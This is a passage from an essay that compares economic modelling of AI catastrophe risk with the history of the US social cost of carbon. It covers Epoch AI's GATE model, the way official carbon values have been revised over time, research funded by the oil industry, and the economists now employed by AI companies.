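The research institute Epoch AI describes *GATE* (2025) as an integrated assessment model for AI automation. It has three parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third turns automated work into economic output, some of which people reinvest in AI. As in DICE, an imaginary planner chooses the path of investment that gives the highest discounted welfare.

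GATE has no damage function. It treats the heat that computers give off only as a limit on how many the world can run. Users can switch on an add-on for externalities, but it covers only positive ones, such as discoveries that help a developer's rivals. The planner therefore has reasons to invest more than companies do, but none to hold back for safety. Likewise, if DICE's damage coefficient were set to zero, its optimal carbon tax would be zero.

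Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's default settings give world growth of 23 per cent in 2027. The optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the size of OpenAI's Stargate project. They explain that wages worldwide come to about $50 trillion a year, so spending heavily to automate work sooner would pay off.

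A rough estimate of the damage shows how much the model leaves out. Suppose investing at this pace raised the chance of human extinction by 1 percentage point. If each of eight billion lives is valued at only $1 million, a tenth of the usual American figure, the expected loss is $80 trillion, more than three times the investment. The gains from automation recur every year, so including this loss wouldn't necessarily reverse the recommendation. But a model that omits a loss this large can't be used to determine how much to invest.

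An economist who reviewed the GATE model for Epoch AI praised its treatment of technology, especially the distinction between better hardware, which helps only new machines, and better software, which helps all of them. The reviewer objected that GATE holds fixed the way people and AI complement each other, even though an AI that does routine work for an expert today might replace the expert later. The reviewer also pointed out that AI research can have bad side effects that developers don't pay for, such as losing control of weapons or dangerous germs, and concluded that "slowing down development may be socially good". The reviewer suggested studying such externalities as one of the easiest next steps.

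With 2027 a few weeks away, the growth forecast looks far too high, since world output has been growing by about 3 per cent a year. Potlogea and Ho never believed the forecast, which they called "far too aggressive to be plausible", and Epoch AI warns users that the model's quantitative predictions are unreliable and are not the institute's own forecasts. The growth in the model depends on an investment that nobody made, so we can learn little from the miss about what spending $25 trillion would have done. But Potlogea and Ho also took the model as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, and the miss does count against that. The model's best policy is fifty times larger than anything investors have contemplated, and an error in the model is a likelier explanation than underinvestment on that scale.

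Models of AI catastrophe need a forecast of growth as well as a probability of disaster, and economists disagree about growth almost as widely as researchers disagree about extinction. The GATE model predicts growth of 12 per cent once AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, even with add-ons that account for cautious investors, spillovers between companies and displaced workers who never find new tasks. Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years.

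### Which faults carry over

Modellers of AI risk can easily repeat several of the old mistakes, such as counting one opinion many times or leaving out a harm because nobody has measured it. Jones also had to choose the shape of his curve, as Nordhaus and Weitzman did. In his hazard function, each extra dollar of safety spending is less useful than the last. If safety research instead achieved little until it reached some critical size, the best budget could be very different, and nobody could detect the mistake from existing data.

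Other problems are worse for AI than for climate. Climate economists could study hot years to learn about hotter ones, but the closest equivalent for AI would be a smaller disaster. The experts in the 2026 survey thought that if an event on the scale of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage happens by 2050, there is an even chance that it happens by 2035, so some data may arrive. But a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would mean about 800 million deaths, and going from 50 deaths to 800 million is a far longer extrapolation than going from 1.5°C of warming to 6°C. A small accident could also lead to better safeguards, which would make the larger disaster less likely, in addition to providing evidence about it.

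Errors in estimates of AI catastrophe would also be harder to find. Bearpark and colleagues could trace a wrong climate estimate to data from Uzbekistan because Kotz and colleagues had used figures that anyone could check. A researcher who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10 per cent has no such figures to offer. Critics can ask for the reasoning, and Carlsmith's chain of steps gives them more to examine than a single number, but each step is still a judgement. Climate estimates have risen over thirty years partly because economists kept finding faults in one another's data. Estimates of AI catastrophe could stay wrong for just as long without anyone being able to show it.

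How much this disagreement matters depends on the decision. Jones would spend $100 billion a year on AI safety in the United States. At his value of life, ten years of that spending would be worthwhile if it removed about a tenth of the risk that the median superforecaster gave in 2022, or less than a hundredth of the risk that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. Someone who thinks safety research works reasonably well can therefore support the budget without deciding whether the superforecasters or the researchers are right. The disagreement matters more in deciding whether to build the technology at all, because the cutoff for acceptable risk in Jones's 2023 paper, with risk aversion of 2, is 4.9 per cent, almost exactly the researchers' median. Both decisions also need an estimate of how much safety spending lowers the risk, which none of these surveys collected.

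## Who funds the analysis and how governments use it

A government that relies on an uncertain estimate has to choose one figure, which the next government can change. The official US social cost of carbon has changed in this way several times. Oil companies paid economists to estimate what climate policy would cost, and AI companies now employ their own economists.

### The official social cost of carbon

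Until 2010, each American agency chose its own value for the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In one fuel-economy rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 a tonne for harm to the United States and $33 for harm to the world. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) gave every agency the same figures. The group ran DICE, PAGE and a third model, FUND, with the same forecasts and discount rates, then averaged the results. The estimated harm from a tonne emitted in 2010 was $21 at a discount rate of 3 per cent, $5 at 5 per cent and $35 at 2.5 per cent. The group meant these figures for rules that barely change world emissions and left open whether they suited larger policies.

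The table gives the central value of a tonne emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.

| Year of the change | Value | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $32 | First common value: three models, harm to the whole world, 3 per cent |
| 2013 | $53 | Newer versions of the three models |
| 2017 | $7 | Harm to the United States only; a 7 per cent rate alongside 3 per cent |
| 2021 | $51 | Harm to the whole world again, and no 7 per cent rate |
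| 2023 | $190 | New models and damage estimates; 2 per cent |
| 2025 | None | Agencies had to stop using a common value |

In 2013 the group updated the models but left the other inputs unchanged, as the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) later explained. The value rose by about 60 per cent.

President Trump disbanded the group in March 2017. GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, found that agencies kept using the same models but changed two assumptions. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the value fell from $50 to $7 because agencies stopped counting harm to other countries. They also began to use a 7 per cent rate, which makes harm a century away count for about a thousandth as much as the same harm today.

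The case for counting only domestic harm is that Americans pay for American rules. The magazine *Resources* objected that this ignores reciprocity, since what the United States does affects how much other countries cut their emissions. If every country counted only the harm to itself, each would ignore most of the damage its emissions cause.

President Biden revived the group on his first day in office. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) went back to the 2016 values, adjusted for inflation, as a stopgap. The group thought these values were probably too low and promised new ones by January 2022, but never issued them. Two groups of states sued, according to Harvard EELP's *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (Carbon Dioxide, Methane, Nitrous Oxide)* (2017, since updated). A federal judge in Louisiana blocked the stopgap values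 in February 2022, and an appeals court let the government use them again a month later. Both lawsuits failed because the states could not show that the values had harmed them, so the appeals courts never had to decide whether $51 was reasonable.

The EPA published its own estimate of $190 in November 2023. Inflation explains only the rise from $42 to $51, although the journalist Lisa Friedman wrote that the figure "was adjusted for inflation and jumped to $190". At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the stopgap value was $76 and the EPA's was $120, so the new models and damage estimates added nearly 60 per cent. Lowering the central discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent then more than doubled the result.

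Research therefore twice raised the value by about 60 per cent. Decisions about whose harm counts and how much to discount it changed the value more, in both directions. No law fixed the value, so a president could change it by executive order. The National Academies had recommended most of the EPA's improvements in January 2017. The agency took almost seven years to make them, and 14 months later a new president disbanded the working group again.

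In May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, the White House's acting head of regulation, ended the common dollar value for emissions. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, Clark (2025) told agencies that they would have few or no occasions to put a dollar value on emissions, because the uncertainties were "too great". He listed economic growth, population, technology and the discount rate, all of which economists had worried about for decades. He also listed whether emissions are changing the climate at all, a question climate scientists settled long ago.

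### What the missing number changed

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with the vehicle emissions limits that depended on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the agency's 2024 and 2026 calculations. In 2024 the EPA put a dollar value on the climate and health benefits of the latest limits and found a net gain of almost $2.3 trillion. In 2026 it estimated that repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions by 2055. Without putting a value on the climate or health effects, it estimated that the net effect of repeal would be anything from a loss of $180 billion to a gain of $920 billion.

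The result depends heavily on which official value in the table is used. If we ignore the timing of the emissions, 8.3 billion tonnes do about $1.6 trillion of harm at $190 a tonne, which turns even the EPA's most favourable scenario into a large loss. At $51 the harm is about $420 billion, and that scenario still shows a gain. At $7 the harm is about $60 billion, which has little effect on the result. The scenario breaks even at roughly $110 a tonne.

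The EPA published scenarios that differed by $1.1 trillion, mostly because of assumptions about fuel, so uncertainty alone can't explain why it left the climate out.

The agency then repealed the carbon limits for power plants, as Law360 reported in *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that this could cost $1.5 trillion more than it saves, even without counting the harm from dirtier air. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, has sued. In *The EPA Cooks the Books in Trying to Cook the Planet* (2026), its staff members Hankins, Doniger and Levin accuse the agency of hiding the full effects.

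Even the $190 value was only an input to cost-benefit tests, not a tax anyone paid. Most carbon prices that companies pay are far below what economists advised. Official values also vary between countries. Canada adopted the American method and used $38 for 2020. Germany used $218 for 2016 because it discounts the distant future less and weights losses according to who suffers them.

### What the oil industry paid for

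The oil industry was more interested in the cost of climate policy than in the cost of carbon. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) follows a group of economists at the American consulting firm Charles River Associates from 1991 to the 2010s. Franta, a historian, used their published reports, newspapers, the Congressional Record and an interview with one of the economists, Paul Bernstein, but details of their models are still secret. He discloses that he has worked as a consulting expert in climate lawsuits, to which his findings may be relevant.

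The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, commissioned the first report from David Montgomery, an economist who had worked for the government under three presidents. Montgomery found that cutting emissions by a fifth would take a tax of $200 a ton and lower American output by 1.7 per cent in 2020. He expected that preventing warming would bring no benefit before 2100, and never more than 0.5 per cent of output after that.

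The consultants later studied the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions. Their model of the world economy used labour, capital and energy as inputs. It treated an economy without climate policy as already working as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to cost something. Most of the emissions cuts came from using less energy, because clean energy was available only at six times the price of fossil fuel, or four times in a more optimistic case, and never got cheaper. The model did not count the benefits of avoided warming or cleaner air.

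Bernstein believes the Institute knew that such a model would show a cost. He still thinks the cost estimates were sound, but regrets that he couldn't tell "the whole story". In his view, the models were suitable for comparing two ways of reaching the same target, but not for deciding whether to have one.

Politicians quoted the results for nearly two decades. Senators used them against the Kyoto treaty and a series of bills to cap American emissions, often without mentioning who had paid for them. President Trump cited a report by some of the same economists in 2017 when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Franta concludes that the consultants "played a key role" in defeating or delaying these policies.

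The citations don't prove much, because a senator who already opposes a bill will look for a study to quote. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy, and probably few of those senators needed a consultant to persuade them. The industry also spent millions on advertising and on threatening senators in close races, and Franta can't separate the effect of the models from that of the money. He has better evidence that the estimates became standard. In 2013 Senator James Inhofe told Congress that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever challenged the firm.

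### Whether the estimates were wrong

An estimate isn't wrong because of who paid for it. In 1991 the Department of Energy calculated that the same cut in emissions would require a tax of $500 a ton, more than twice Montgomery's figure, though the administration at the time also opposed limits on emissions. Montgomery's cost is also in line with DICE. If emissions would otherwise have grown by half, bringing them to a fifth below their starting level means eliminating 47 per cent of them, which costs about 1.5 per cent of output by DICE's 2023 formula. Even his very low estimate of damage was higher than the quarter of 1 per cent that Nordhaus could measure for the United States in 1991.

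But Nordhaus raised that figure to allow for what he couldn't measure, weighed it against the cost of cutting emissions, and recommended a carbon tax. The climate news site Drilled notes that this put him at odds with the studies the industry was funding. The consultants' models counted only the cost of cutting emissions, and the industry used the results to argue for doing nothing. A funder can bias the analysis without falsifying results, by choosing the question and advertising the answer. This kind of bias is hard to correct when the model is secret. Cline could rerun DICE with his own assumptions and reach a different conclusion, but nobody outside the firm could rerun the consultants' models.

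University economists also took industry money. In Mother Jones' *How Economists Helped Big Oil Obstruct Climate Action for Decades*, Franta says that professors with oil and gas funding surprised him most, and that some of them made "even more outlandish" claims than the consultants.

### Economists at AI companies

Jones, whose models of AI catastrophe are the best known, has been a paid employee of the AI company Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford and the NBER. According to his author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his journal essay published on the website Huxiu, Anthropic approached him after the essay was finished and in proof.

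Jones's job at Anthropic cannot explain *AI and Our Economic Future*. The working paper he circulated before taking the job already had the warning about hackers and virology labs, in almost the same words as the published abstract. His 2025 model, which justified very large safety budgets, is even older. Readers have more reason to check the assumptions in whatever he writes next, especially on subjects that affect Anthropic's profits. He is on leave from his university, which may help, since an economist with a post to return to risks less by displeasing an employer.

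Other economists have similar ties. OpenAI hired Ronnie Chatterji, a Duke University professor, as its first chief economist in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic appointed a council of outside economic advisers that included Cowen, who had doubted the extinction risk long before then. Tom Cunningham, who helped organise the July 2026 statement on jobs, left OpenAI's economics team in 2025. *Wired* reported that he had told colleagues the team was torn between doing rigorous research and advocating for the company. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's work.

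The American Economic Association, which published Jones's essay, requires authors to name any interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more in the past three years. The rule covers journal articles but not interviews or testimony to Congress. It would have made little difference in the case of Charles River Associates' 1991 report, which named its funder, because the oil lobbyists left the name out when they quoted the report in newspapers. Readers also can't learn from disclosure which results a company decided not to publish.

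Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models and pays for some outside research. In September 2026 it released three scenarios for the American economy and a tool that lets people enter their own assumptions. In the most extreme scenario, output grows by 15 per cent a year and unemployment rises well above its level in a normal recession. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges the tool leaves out "possible catastrophic risks".

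The oil consultants also left out the largest harm, but here the omission is weak evidence of bias, because GATE leaves it out too and a company trying to make itself look good would be unlikely to predict mass unemployment. Insiders can also be wrong without being dishonest. The economist Ben Moll thinks people at AI companies expect explosive growth because they generalise from their own part of the economy, a mistake he says German industry insiders made about the 2022 gas crisis.

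### Which way the money pushes

Oil companies mostly resisted emissions limits because these would have cut their sales, but several heads of AI companies have asked for limits on their own industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei followed it with a detailed plan for legislation. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies bend regulation to serve themselves.

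Sacks has a point, because fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. If outside testing costs $50 million for each model, a company with $50 billion in sales can easily pay, but a start-up with $50 million in sales cannot. A common speed limit would also spare the leading companies from having to outspend each other. But a rule can help the leaders and still make everyone safer. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race even when they expect to lose by it, so a limit that bound them all would benefit both the firms and the people they put at risk.

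A company also risks little by asking for a rule that is unlikely to pass. ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax for years. In 2021 Greenpeace activists secretly filmed one of its lobbyists, who said that the tax wasn't going to happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. AI companies would better show that they are sincere by backing a specific bill that would slow their own next model. The industry is also divided. In 2025 a group of technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, put more than $100 million into a political fund that favours light regulation.

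These mixed motives make it harder to correct estimates of AI risk for bias. A reader who knew that the oil industry had paid for a study could guess that it overstated the cost of climate policy. A high estimate of danger can help an AI company by making its product seem powerful or keeping rivals out, but it can also hurt the company by leading governments to block its next model or by scaring off investors. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) considers what Anthropic and OpenAI might have to list among the risks when they sell shares to the public. Companies that sell shares can face lawsuits for misleading buyers, so they may describe the risk of extinction more carefully in a prospectus than in an interview.

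### An official estimate of AI risk

No government appears to use an official probability of AI catastrophe in cost-benefit analysis. The closest American equivalent is a 2024 assessment of global catastrophes that the research organisation RAND wrote for the Department of Homeland Security under a 2022 law. It covers AI alongside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war, but describes the danger from AI mostly in words rather than numbers.

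The changes that shrank the social cost of carbon in 2017 would not make an official estimate of AI risk negligible. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of human extinction ten years from now by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $800 billion counting everyone on Earth, or $34 billion counting only Americans. Discounting the American figure at 7 per cent still leaves about $17 billion. A government that wanted to reject the rule would have to dispute the probability. It could use the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent rather than the AI researchers' 5 per cent, or deny that the rule would reduce the risk.

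It could also declare the uncertainties too great, as Clark did. That argument would be more persuasive for AI than it was for carbon, because AI has no equivalent of weather records or climate physics with which to rebut it. The calculation would then include the costs to companies but not the benefits.

Agencies could partly avoid this problem with a break-even calculation, which works out how much good a rule would have to do to justify its cost. White House guidance has long suggested this method when officials cannot estimate a benefit, and the Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism. A $10 billion rule on AI would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 340,000, counting only Americans now alive and ignoring discounting.

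Officials would then only have to judge whether the rule could plausibly achieve that much. The superforecasters and the AI researchers could agree that it would, as with Jones's safety budget. Someone who thinks the rule would not affect the risk would still reject it, and an administration that opposed the rule could decline to do the calculation.
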